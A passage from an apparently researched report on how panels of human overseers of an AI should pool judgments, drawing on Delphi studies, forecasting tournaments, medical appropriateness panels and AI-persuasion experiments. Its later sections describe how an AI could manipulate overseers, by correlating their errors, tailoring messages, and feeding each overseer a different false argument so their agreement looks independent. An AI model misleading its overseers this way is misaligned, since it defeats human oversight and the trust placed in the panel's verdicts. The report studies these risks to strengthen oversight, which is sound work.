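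According to Medical Xpress' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds* (2015), teams predicted world events better than individuals did, and laypeople could learn to forecast well without access to classified records. In the project's second year, the organisers put the most accurate forecasters, called superforecasters, together in elite teams, and the project's lead over its competitors grew. Members of the best teams explained their forecasts at greater length, commented more on each other's, and shared this work more evenly than members of other teams.

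This is some of the better evidence for letting people exchange reasons. Unlike Dalkey's students, the forecasters could find new facts and share them. But the elite teams benefited both from teamwork and from being made up of the best people. The amount of discussion is also hard to interpret, because forecasters who care about being right probably comment more and do more research.

An organisation with seven overseers has to choose whether they exchange reasons or work separately. The comparison between teams and individuals doesn't settle this, because a team that is more accurate than one person might still be no more accurate than the average of seven people's separate forecasts.

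### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock and colleagues later organised the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which persuasion was part of the task. It ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants estimated the chances of various disasters up to 2100 and also made many shorter-term forecasts.

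The tournament had four stages. Participants first worked alone, as in Delphi, and then in teams, where superforecasters and experts could question each other and revise their forecasts. They wrote out their reasons, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that persuaded others. Few panels of overseers could expect as much time or money as the tournament had. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* asked for people who could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks, and offered them between $2,000 and $10,000.

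The two camps hardly converged. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives these median estimates for the period up to 2100:

| | Catastrophe | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The two sides disagreed most about AI. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

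They thought this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed each clue impartially. It makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when no outcome will soon embarrass them. In support of this, Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

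Participants who commented on the institute's announcement had more mundane explanations. One remembered waiting more than a week for replies, and by then he had forgotten the details of the question. He never felt much connection with his team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such complex subjects, and had wanted to set up calls. If they are right, the anonymity and slow written exchange that protect Delphi panellists from pressure can also stop them from understanding each other. About half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out before the end, so those who stayed may not have been typical of those who started.

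Dalkey's students moved readily towards a median because they had no stake in the number of telephones in Africa. People with settled views on a contested subject moved very little, even when they could earn money by persuading each other. Overseers with strong opinions about AI may behave more like the second group, in which case they would lose little independence by exchanging reasons but also learn little. Overseers with no opinion on an unfamiliar technical proposal would probably be easier to move, which could make their judgments more or less accurate.

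### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* puts the gap between the tournament's most and least accurate groups at only 0.18 standard deviations.

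Both groups underestimated progress in AI. One question was when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This happened in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

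The superforecasters and the experts had different backgrounds and disagreed sharply about the long-term danger from AI. Even so, they erred in the same direction on both subjects. Averaging the two groups' hydrogen forecasts still gives a price more than $3 too low. Choosing overseers with different outlooks is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that their errors will cancel.

The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants' forecasts, a far larger difference than the one between superforecasters and experts. But individuals did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The median may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events, which did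 not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of discussion, because none of them is between forecasts made before the teams met and forecasts made afterwards. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' experiment allows that comparison for its World Cup forecasts, but language models made those forecasts, and none of the models had a position to defend.

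The tournament participants who were most accurate on the 38 questions had no consistent tendency towards high or low estimates of long-term risk. The institute therefore could not use short-term accuracy to decide which camp to believe about the rest of the century. Giving more weight to overseers who have done well on questions with known answers would be reasonable for similar questions, but their track records might not show whose judgment to trust about an AI plan whose effects would take decades to appear.

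### What result would settle the question

The evidence so far is much stronger for averaging private judgments than for any later step. A second round with numerical feedback probably helps a little. Sharing reasons or holding a discussion seems to improve accuracy further on some tasks but not others, and the studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show why.

A decisive experiment would randomly assign comparable experts to panels that differ in one step at a time:

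- they answer once, alone;
- they answer twice, with no feedback;
- they see the median and quartiles before answering again;
- they also see written reasons;
- they discuss the question, and then answer again alone;
- they hold an ordinary meeting and have to agree.

Comparing the second and third conditions would separate the effect of feedback from the effect of reconsidering a forecast. Comparing the fourth and fifth would show whether discussion adds anything to an exchange of written reasons. All panels would forecast the same future events, so nobody could already know the outcomes. On some questions every panellist would get the same information, and on others each would get a different part of it, because discussion should help most when people know different things.

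The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two methods at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly 16/d² groups per method, where d is the difference in average error divided by the standard deviation of the groups' errors. With 11 groups per method, as in Graefe and Armstrong's study, d would have to be about 1.2, which is a very large effect. To detect a d of 0.5, researchers would need 64 groups per method. With five people in each group, that is 320 people per method and 1,920 for all six. Asking each group more questions would somewhat reduce the number of groups needed, because chance would affect each group's average error less.

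If panellists who answered once and alone did about as well as everyone else, organisations could skip the later rounds. If private answers given after a discussion were clearly the most accurate, and mainly on questions where the panellists had different information, that would strongly support letting overseers talk after they have made their own judgments. If ordinary meetings were the most accurate by a similar margin, that would count against both Delphi and the nominal group technique.

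Even if one method had clearly won, the experiment would have shown its advantage only among people whom nobody was trying to mislead. To learn whether the result holds for overseers of an AI, researchers would have to repeat the experiment and show every panellist an AI-written argument that is sound on some questions and misleading on others. They could then check whether the method that works best when panellists make their own honest mistakes is also best at catching a mistake they all got from the AI.

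## Do the procedures work for policy and moral questions?

Some questions that overseers face have no answer that anyone can check later. Suppose an AI recommends that a city test the wells of an outlying village once a year instead of once a month, and spend the savings on the main water supply, because this would prevent more illness overall. The city could later count how many people had fallen ill, but it could not check in the same way whether it had been fair to put the villagers at greater risk. Researchers cannot score such judgments for accuracy, as they do with forecasts, so they have mainly measured how far people's answers change after feedback and whether separate panels reach the same conclusion.

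### Dalkey's tests for value judgments

Dalkey's experiments at RAND dealt only with facts, but by 1969 organisations were also using Delphi to set objectives, for example by asking panellists to divide 100 points among a list of goals. Dalkey noted the prevailing opinion that value judgments cannot be true or accurate in any clear sense, but he found this hard to reconcile with how people behave. Directors who set a company's goals would be unlikely to accept that any other list would have been just as good, so they seem to presume that there is something to get right.

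If there is, Dalkey argued, a panel's value judgments should meet three conditions:

1. People's answers are not arbitrary. Asking the same person twice is a poor check, because people remember what they said. Dalkey suggested looking at the spread of the panel's answers instead. A single hump counts in favour, while a flat spread or one with a peak at each end counts against.
2. Answers converge when panellists see a summary of each other's.
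3. Two very similar panels give similar answers, and feedback moves both in the same direction.

He thought that if most of a panel's judgments failed these tests, they would have very little substance. He added in a footnote that people converge very little when they express personal values, because they are essentially reporting how they feel about a question. The wording of a question may therefore matter a good deal. An overseer asked how she feels about the change to the village's tests might ignore the median, whereas one asked how fair the change is might treat her colleagues' answers as evidence.

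Dalkey and Rourke (1971), in *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments*, applied the tests to two groups of UCLA students. The students listed what they considered important to higher education and the quality of life, then rated each item. The ratings generally had a single peak, correlated highly between the two groups, and converged about as much as answers to factual questions do. Dalkey and Rourke concluded that Delphi suits value questions as well as factual ones.

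Students at the same university probably share many values. OBrien (1978), in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, reviewed comparisons of more varied groups, and most of those groups also agreed. In Cleveland, research staff, people who helped run services and lay leaders rated the services that a Jewish community federation offered, and the three sets of ratings correlated surprisingly highly. In another case, engineering and sociology students gave much the same answers as 58 senior scientists and science administrators about how technology would affect American values. OBrien concluded that planners have no good reason to consult only experts. The groups may have agreed because people who live in the same country at the same time share many assumptions, whether or not they are experts.

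Because the tests detect agreement but not the reasons for it, a panel with such shared assumptions can meet all three conditions and still be wrong. Suppose a panel of slave-owners in 1800 had rated, from 0 to 100, how wrong it was to own slaves. Most would probably have given low ratings, so their answers would have formed a single hump. Some of those who gave higher ratings would have moved toward the median after seeing it, and a second panel of slave-owners would have agreed with the first.

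Larger panels make the problem harder to notice. Suppose that the typical rating among people of a certain background varies across moral questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that individual ratings vary around it with a standard deviation of 30. The correlation between the average ratings of two panels of n such people is then 15²/(15² + 30²/n), which approaches 1 as n grows.

| People in each panel | Correlation between the panels |
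|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 0.88 |

Dalkey found the same pattern when he drew random groups from his students' factual answers: the larger the groups, the more closely their medians agreed. But the formula would give the same correlations whether the typical opinion was right or badly wrong, and persuasion can raise them. If an AI's arguments also shifted everyone's ratings by an amount that varied between questions with a standard deviation of 10, the correlation between two panels of nine would rise from 0.69 to 0.76. An official who measured reliability by agreement between panels would then trust the panels more because the AI had influenced both.

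### Medical panels

The best-studied panels on questions that mix facts with values come from medicine. Whether an operation is appropriate depends on its risks and benefits and on how much weight to give each. RAND's manual for the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method describes the method as a way to identify medical procedures that doctors use too often or too seldom.

The method follows the "estimate, talk, estimate" order. Before and after the meeting, panellists privately rate a long list of scenarios, each describing a type of patient who might have the procedure, from 1 to 9, weighing risks against benefits. At the meeting, each panellist gets a report showing their own ratings and the distribution of the others' ratings, and the panel sometimes revises the list. In RAND's early panels on six procedures, the physicians generally agreed more in their final ratings than in their first ones,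 as Dalkey's second condition requires.

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, tested the third condition by running the whole procedure three times in parallel. They did this for coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart, and for hysterectomy, the removal of the womb. For each treatment, they drew three panels of nine experts at random, within specialties, from lists of professional societies' nominees. The three panels rated the same scenarios independently.

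| Judgment | Agreement between panels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary revascularisation is inappropriate | 94% to 96% | 0.52 |
| Coronary revascularisation is necessary | 92% to 93% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate | 70% to 88% | 0.51 |

Kappa measures how much better the panels agree than they would by chance, with 0 for no better and 1 for perfect agreement. It can be low even when the percentage of agreement is high. Suppose two panels each call 50 out of 1,000 scenarios inappropriate, but only 25 scenarios are on both lists, so each panel accepts half of the scenarios the other rejects. They still agree on 950 scenarios, or 95%, mostly because both accept 925 of them. Panels that picked their 50 at random would agree on about 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.47.

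Such differences had large effects when Shekelle and colleagues applied the panels' criteria to patients who had had the operations. The proportion of cases classed as inappropriate varied by 100% depending on the panel, so one panel's standards could imply about twice as much overuse as another's, while the proportion classed as necessary varied by only 20%. Shekelle and colleagues called the method "far from perfect". They thought it might be useful for comparing populations, but advised against using its criteria alone to decide how to treat an individual patient. Shekelle also co-wrote a later review, *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012), whose title is more favourable about the method as a tool for assessing overuse and underuse.

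The two assessments are compatible, because a measure can be reliable enough to use across thousands of operations but not for a single one. An organisation that asks one panel about one AI proposal is closer to the doctor with one patient, since it cannot know whether another equally well-chosen panel would have reached the opposite verdict.

Researchers have also run the method entirely by post and compared the results with those of panels that met. Agreement between the two versions, measured by kappa, was 0.57 for overuse of coronary revascularisation, 0.70 for overuse of hysterectomy and 0.76 for underuse of coronary revascularisation. This is about as well as panels that meet agree with each other. One version classed the operation as appropriate and the other as inappropriate in only 3 of 636 hysterectomy cases. The meeting seems to have made little difference to the verdicts, which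 gives some support to keeping overseers apart, although nobody could tell which version's verdicts were better.

### Who is on the panel and what they read

A panel's composition and briefing can change its answer. *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement* (Hutchings, Raine and colleagues, 2005) describes an English experiment with 135 general practitioners (GPs) and 42 mental health professionals in 16 groups. The groups judged whether treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and antidepressants were appropriate for irritable bowel syndrome, chronic fatigue syndrome and chronic back pain. Members rated the treatments privately, met with a facilitator, and rated them again. Some groups contained only GPs while others were mixed, and only some received a review of the research.

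The groups' verdicts matched the research evidence in only 51% of 192 scenarios. They matched more often when the group had received the review, when the group contained only GPs, and when the evidence fitted what clinicians already believed. Telling groups to assume ideal or realistic health budgets made no difference to how often their verdicts matched the evidence.

The effect of the review supports the concern that whoever writes the briefing can steer a panel. In this experiment, the review moved groups towards the published research, but one slanted by an AI could presumably move them away from it. Clinicians also seem to have resisted evidence that contradicted their beliefs, which is only partly reassuring. Overseers who did the same would resist some misleading arguments from an AI, but also some correct ones.

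The advantage of GP-only groups is more surprising, since a mixed group has more expertise to draw on. It does not mean that overseers should all come from one profession. Agreement with published research is a reasonable standard for judging whether a therapy relieves back pain, but there is no equivalent standard for judging whether the villagers' extra risk is fair. On a question like that, a panel's membership partly determines whose values it applies.

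Paul Nutt, in a study OBrien describes, compared health-planning groups of experts with groups of consumers, all using the nominal group technique. The experts' plans were of considerably higher quality, but the consumers produced more innovative plans, which the experts found unacceptable. A panel of experts alone might never have considered those plans.

### Sackman's critique

In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) argued that Delphi creates artificial agreement and recommended that companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi until it had been scientifically shown to work. RAND published the report, and the US Air Force, which had also sponsored Dalkey's experiments, paid for it.

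Sackman objected mainly to the feedback. Panellists know that the organisers will report the median as the group's best estimate, so showing them the median amounts to giving them the "correct" answer. Dissenters bear the burden of explaining their answers, and by the third or fourth round even the stubborn ones tend to give in to spare everyone another round. He thought consensus was authentic only when people agreed because they had learned more and heard both sides argued.

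He compared a Delphi panel to people in a 1936 experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. They sat in a dark room and estimated how far a point of light had moved. The light was fixed, but it appears to drift when there is nothing to compare it with. People's estimates differed when they were alone but soon converged when they heard each other's, so they came to agree about a movement that had not happened.

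Sackman also cited a study by Douglas McGregor, who asked people in the 1930s to predict the membership of the US Communist Party for the following year. People given no information gave answers that ranged into the millions. When McGregor gave people the true figures for earlier years, 83% predicted between 30,000 and 40,000. When he gave people figures five times too high, 76% predicted between 150,000 and 200,000. The people with false figures agreed almost as closely as those with true ones, even though they had not influenced each other. Overseers who have all read the same briefing from an AI are in a situation more like McGregor's study than Sherif's experiment.

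Two of Sackman's other complaints bear on moral questions. He says that panellists answer too quickly. As a panellist for Bell Canada, he timed himself on a 207-item questionnaire and averaged 19 seconds per item. He also says that anonymity removes accountability, because the director reports the group's opinion as if it were nobody's in particular, panellists can blame unnamed colleagues for anything they dislike, and the client can claim to have had no part in the result. An overseer might well take more care over the villagers if she knew she would have to defend her vote to them, but she might also be more afraid to cast an unpopular vote.

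Delphi's supporters responded in a special issue of *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 1975. According to OBrien, Helmer called the report a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception, though he accepted that Delphi was open to many justified criticisms and needed much more research. Another writer, Twiss, thought Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support but had gained some credibility from being published by RAND. OBrien concluded in 1978 that Delphi's validity had still not been established after 25 years of use.

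Sackman overstated his case in places. He described consensus as the goal of Delphi, although Dalkey had not sought unanimity. He also conceded that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable. On factual questions, feedback moved Dalkey's medians towards the truth more often than away from it, so conformity cannot fully explain why panellists converged. But we cannot get this kind of evidence for moral questions. If seven overseers come to agree that the village plan is fair, no later measurement will show whether they learned something or just gave in.

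Later experiments suggest that the way feedback is displayed affects how much people conform. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) cites one in which panellists were more likely to move towards the group's opinion if they saw that over 75% of the group agreed. In another, experts changed their judgments less often when they could see their own previous answer, though this had no detectable effect on the final level of consensus. If a facilitator's choice of display affects how many panellists change their judgments, those changes alone are poor evidence that the panellists found the reasons convincing.

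### Drop-out and thresholds

A panel's level of agreement can rise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 20 overseers vote on the village plan, and the organisation has defined consensus as 75% in favour. In the first round, 13 (65%) vote in favour and 7 vote against. If three of those 7 get tired of defending their view and leave, 13 of the remaining 17 (76%) are in favour, and the organisation can announce a consensus.

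Losing 15% of a panel is ordinary. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing which outcomes clinical trials should measure, gives examples of drop-out from 0% to 17%. In one large study of surgery for oesophageal cancer, 15% of the professionals and 17% of the patients left between the first and second rounds. *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, a systematic review, notes that dissenters may leave more often than others, in which case the final figures overestimate agreement. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned* adds that those who leave may just have less time or interest, and that researchers seldom report such losses openly.

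Organisers can look for this bias if they keep the early answers. In *Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data*, the protocol for a Delphi study on clinical trial data, the organisers planned to compare the ratings of people who withdrew with those of people who finished. They also planned to invite people to the second round even if they had missed the first, to reduce the chance of a false consensus.

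The definition of consensus leaves even more room for choice. Schifano and Niederberger reviewed 287 health studies that used Delphi to find consensus, and 81% of the studies defined it as a percentage of panellists who agree. That percentage depends on which ratings count as agreement. Suppose 20 overseers rate the fairness of the village plan from 1 to 9. Four give it a 3, two a 5, five a 6, six a 7 and three an 8. If 6 or above counts as agreement, 70% agree that the plan is fair, but if only 7 or above counts, 45% do. An organisation that chose its definition after seeing the ratings could report whichever result it preferred.

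Schifano and Niederberger cite an experiment that found a similar effect. It compared scales of three, five and nine points, all with a 75% threshold for consensus. Panellists reached consensus least often on the five-point scale and most often on the nine-point scale, but the researchers counted different numbers of points as agreement on each scale.

### What ACCORD requires

Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024), in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, published a checklist of 35 items for anyone who reports a consensus exercise in health research, whether it used Delphi, a nominal group or another method. It covers what researchers should disclose, not how they should run a panel. Among other things, they should:

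- define consensus and explain why they chose that definition;
- state whether items that had already met the definition went into later rounds;
- explain any departure from the original plan, such as a change in the rule for stopping;
- report the number of panellists and the response rate at each step;
- list anything they modified or removed along the way, and say when and why;
- describe the feedback, and any evidence they gave to the panel;
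- state whether the steering committee took part in the panel's decisions.

This would expose many, but not all, of the practices that Sackman complained about. The checklist requires researchers to say whether they registered their plan in advance, but not to register one. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* recommends registration as best practice because it lets readers see what changed. Without it, readers must take the researchers' word that they set the threshold before they saw the votes. Researchers must also report how many panellists remained at each step, but not whether those who left had disagreed with the rest.

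Gattrell and colleagues used Delphi to develop the checklist and followed their own rules in reporting it. Of the 133 people they invited, 72 agreed to take part, and 58, 54 and 51 completed the three rounds. To enter the checklist, an item needed the support of at least 80% of respondents over two rounds. Support for one item, which asked researchers to describe the role of patients and the public, went from 87.5% to 73.1% and then 76.0%. The panel had therefore rejected it, but the 11-member steering committee unanimously put it back.

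The committee argued that patient involvement is essential in many exercises, and that some panellists had objected to the wording or thought the item applied only to certain topics. It also considered its separation from the panel a strength, because the item might otherwise have been dropped. The committee may be right, but the published result on this item was its judgment and not the panel's. Readers know this only because the researchers disclosed it. If an organisation overruled its overseers on an AI's proposal, the public would need the same kind of disclosure to know who had made the decision.

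### The Policy Delphi

In about 1970, the American researcher Murray Turoff designed the Policy Delphi, a version of Delphi that avoids manufactured consensus by not seeking consensus. The facilitator looks for the strongest arguments on each side and uses later rounds to find out exactly where people disagree. The panel should be varied, because a group of like-minded people would leave out some positions. The result is a description of the options and objections, which somebody else uses to make a decision.

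Panellists usually rate a proposal on several scales, such as how desirable, feasible and important it is. This can reveal disagreements that a single rating would hide. Suppose two overseers give the village plan 30 out of 100. One thinks annual tests would miss most contamination. The other thinks the plan would work as the AI predicts but would treat the villagers unfairly. On separate scales, the first would rate the plan low on feasibility and the second would rate it low on desirability. Better data might change the first overseer's mind, but it would not address the second overseer's objection.

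Schifano and Niederberger report that mixed panels generally reach consensus on fewer points than uniform ones. This is a drawback of including different professions or members of the public when the organiser wants consensus, but a reason to include them in a Policy Delphi.

### Two studies of AI policy

*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes a Policy Delphi on European AI governance, with 29 experts and two rounds in mid-2024. The organisers had tested their questions at a meeting of experts in Brussels in October 2023. Panellists judged how feasible, desirable and important proposals were, and explained their answers. The first round was meant to identify the issues they disagreed on most, including the risks of AI, gaps in the European Union's rules, how to keep regulation from quickly becoming outdated, how far citizens should take part, global cooperation, and whether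 Europe needs an industrial policy for AI.

The number of academics fell from eight in the first round to six in the second, and few people from industry took part. In groups this small, two departures can remove a quarter of the academic opinion. A Policy Delphi can only record disagreements between people on the panel, so this one may have missed distinctive objections that companies would probably have had on questions such as industrial policy.

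*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a much larger panel of 272 international experts, who answered three rounds of questions between September and November 2025. They rated, among other things, who is vulnerable to the risks of AI and who is responsible for dealing with them. Between rounds they saw charts of everyone's ratings, summaries of the reasons for them, and the original comments. The comments were a useful safeguard because panellists could check whether a summary had left out an objection.

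For the questions about vulnerability and responsibility, which used five-point scales, the researchers defined consensus as at least 90% of responses within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it. This is stricter than most definitions, but if all 272 experts answered, as many as 27 could still disagree completely. For questions with continuous answers, the researchers considered standard thresholds unsuitable, so they reported averages and distributions instead of declaring whether there was consensus. This kept any remaining disagreement visible.

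To save panellists time, the organisers filled in each person's earlier answers in later rounds. Panellists could therefore keep their positions without effort, which removes some of the pressure to give in that Sackman described. But it also makes stable answers harder to interpret, because an expert who left a rating unchanged may have considered and rejected the new arguments, or may not have read them.

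### Overseers and a moral argument

None of these studies tested a panel judging a moral argument from an AI, so applying their findings to overseers requires inference. The AI's argument for the village plan combines a prediction about illness with a claim about what the city owes the villagers. If overseers give one rating for the whole plan, an inflated prediction could raise their ratings even if their moral views stayed the same. The organisation could instead ask for private estimates of the number of illnesses, which it can eventually check, and a separate rating of how fair the plan would be if the AI's prediction were correct.

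Agreement on the separate fairness rating would still be hard to interpret. A good moral argument should change people's minds, so all seven overseers might raise their ratings for a good reason, such as the AI pointing out that the residents of a poor district face a far greater risk than the villagers and have had no say either. They might equally raise them because the AI described the villagers' risk as a small statistical change and the city's illnesses as sick children. The ratings could be the same in both cases, and a second panel that read the same argument would probably agree with the first. The overseers' written reasons would be more informative, since they might show what persuaded each of them.

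If a question has no correct answer, the main justification for private ballots is fairness. They give each overseer an equal say and protect those who might otherwise defer to a superior. But this makes the procedure fair only to the people on the panel. In about a quarter of the health studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, the panel included people the decision would affect, such as patients. A panel of seven city residents could follow every rule of Delphi and still give no vote to the villagers affected by its decision.

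The overseers' final report should also record their disagreement. If four of them accept the plan and three refuse because they think it wrongs the villagers, the city council needs to know about both the split and the objection, and a median of 55 would show neither.

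## How far does a shared AI make people's judgments move together?

An AI that several overseers have consulted can change their ratings in three ways that are easy to confuse. It can shift the average rating, and it can reduce the spread of the ratings. It can also increase the correlation between the overseers' errors, so that they rise and fall together from one plan to the next. The effective number of judges depends on this error correlation, but most experiments on AI persuasion measure the shift in the average rating.

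Suppose that, without an AI, the overseers' errors are independent, have a standard deviation of 15 points, and average zero over many plans. The table shows how four AIs would affect those errors. The AI in the last row makes its own errors, which have a standard deviation of 10 points and are unrelated to the overseers'.

| What the AI does | Average shift | Spread (standard deviation) | Error correlation |
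|---|---|---|---|
| Raises every rating by 10 on every plan | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Raises every rating by 10 on half the plans and lowers it by 10 on the rest | 0 | 15 | 0.31 |
| Supplies correct facts that halve each overseer's error | 0 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Draws every rating halfway towards its own | 0 | 7.5 | 0.31 |

An AI that oversells every plan by 10 points causes a large shift but no error correlation, because the correlation measures how errors vary around their average. An organisation that noticed the overselling could subtract 10 from every rating. No fixed correction would work for an AI that oversells some plans and undersells others, although its average shift is zero.

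A fall in the spread is ambiguous too, because the spread halves both when the overseers learn correct facts and when they all move halfway towards the AI's rating. In the last row, each overseer becomes more accurate, with a typical error of 9 points instead of 15, because the AI is a better judge than any of them. But the average of seven ratings is off by about 5.7 points with or without the AI, and the error in the average of a hundred rises from 1.5 points to 5.1. Someone who measured only individual errors would conclude that this AI clearly helps.

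### How far an AI moves people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including skilled debaters. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some of them later had eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

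| Persuader | Shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The accuracy of the claims mattered less than their number. Whether participants thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

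The AI was significantly more persuasive than the humans on all ten policies and in 45 of the 49 subgroups that the researchers examined, so overseers with different backgrounds might all move the same way. But these averages don't show how often people move together. Of the participants who opposed a policy and then talked to the AI, 48% ended up supporting it. Suppose five overseers all oppose a plan, and each has a 48% chance of changing sides. The AI would win over all five 2.5% of the time if they changed sides independently, and 48% of the time if they always moved together. The figure for a real panel is presumably somewhere in between.

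Calculating an error correlation from a shift therefore requires further assumptions. Suppose an AI argues for accepting half of all plans and refusing the rest, regardless of their merits, and moves every overseer by s points each time. If the overseers' own errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the error correlation is s²/(s² + σ²). For a shift of 14 points, this is 0.47 if σ is 15 and 0.18 if σ is 30, so seven overseers would be equivalent to 1.8 or 3.4 independent ones, respectively. The correlation is lower if overseers respond unevenly. If, on each plan, a random half of the overseers moved 28 points and the rest did not move, the average shift would still be 14 points, but with a σ of 15 the correlation would be 0.32.

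Covert persuasion has had much less effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an eight-week experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, and a third used only the ordinary chatbot. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the open conversation.

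Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that experiments with openly persuasive chatbots probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force voters into such a conversation. But overseers have to read the AI's case as part of their job, so the larger figure is probably the better guide for them. The covert chatbot also pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions, so the 1-point figure is not a shift in the sense of the first table. The chatbot could have changed many minds without moving the average opinion.

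Most of the effect of a conversation wears off. When Hackenburg, Wagner and their co-authors contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In earlier experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). This fading might help a Delphi panel with a month between rounds, if the AI did not contact its members again in the meantime, but it would not help overseers who vote on the day they talk to the AI.

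### Tailored messages

An AI that talks to overseers separately can tailor its case to each of them, but the evidence that this makes it more persuasive is mixed. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues involved 76,977 people and 707 political issues. In some conversations, the AI was given the participant's initial rating and the reasons for it. In others, the researchers had also trained it on data that included facts such as people's age and party. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than 1 point. Telling the AI to provide facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive.

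Argyle (2025) likewise found no evidence that tailored messages persuade people much more than a single generic message. But *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites research in which messages matched to people's personalities or values worked better than generic ones. It also cites a study in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about the other person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on personalisation as conflicting.

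Tailoring an appeal can make it less persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more money than generic appeals in one study but not in another, and appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. An AI that misjudged an overseer might therefore be more persuasive with a standard text. But the AI in these experiments had only limited information about strangers. An AI that had worked with the same seven overseers for a year would know much more about what persuades each of them, so the effect of tailoring might not stay small.

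### Different arguments for the same conclusion

Even if tailoring its arguments to each overseer doesn't make an AI more persuasive, it can make the overseers' agreement look more independent than it is. Suppose the AI falsely tells an engineer that the new water sensors are more reliable, an accountant that they are cheaper to run, and a doctor that faster results will prevent illness. Each overseer accepts the plan and honestly writes down a different reason. An official who reads the three reports sees experts from three fields reaching the same conclusion for different reasons. That would normally be better evidence than three people repeating one argument, but here all three reasons came from the same AI.

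If the AI had given all three overseers the same false argument, that argument would have appeared in all their reports, and one overseer who spotted the flaw could have corrected the other two. Because the arguments were different, someone has to find three flaws. Comparing notes might not help, because the three claims don't contradict each other.

An AI may not need private messages to produce this variety. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making many claims could persuade people because each listener is more likely to hear one that suits them. If so, seven overseers could read the same 37 claims and give seven different reasons for accepting the plan.

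Varied arguments do help the panel in one way, because some of them may fail. Suppose half of an AI's misleading arguments are strong, with an 80% chance of convincing each overseer, and half are weak, with a 20% chance. The AI can't tell which are which. If it gives five overseers the same argument, it convinces all five 16% of the time, mostly when the argument happens to be strong. If it picks a separate argument for each, it convinces all five only 3% of the time, although each overseer's chance of being misled is 50% either way. If it could reliably find a strong argument for each person, it would convince all five 33% of the time. Tailoring had small effects in most of the large experiments, which suggests that AIs were not very good at this, at least with strangers.

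### When opinions and ideas become more alike

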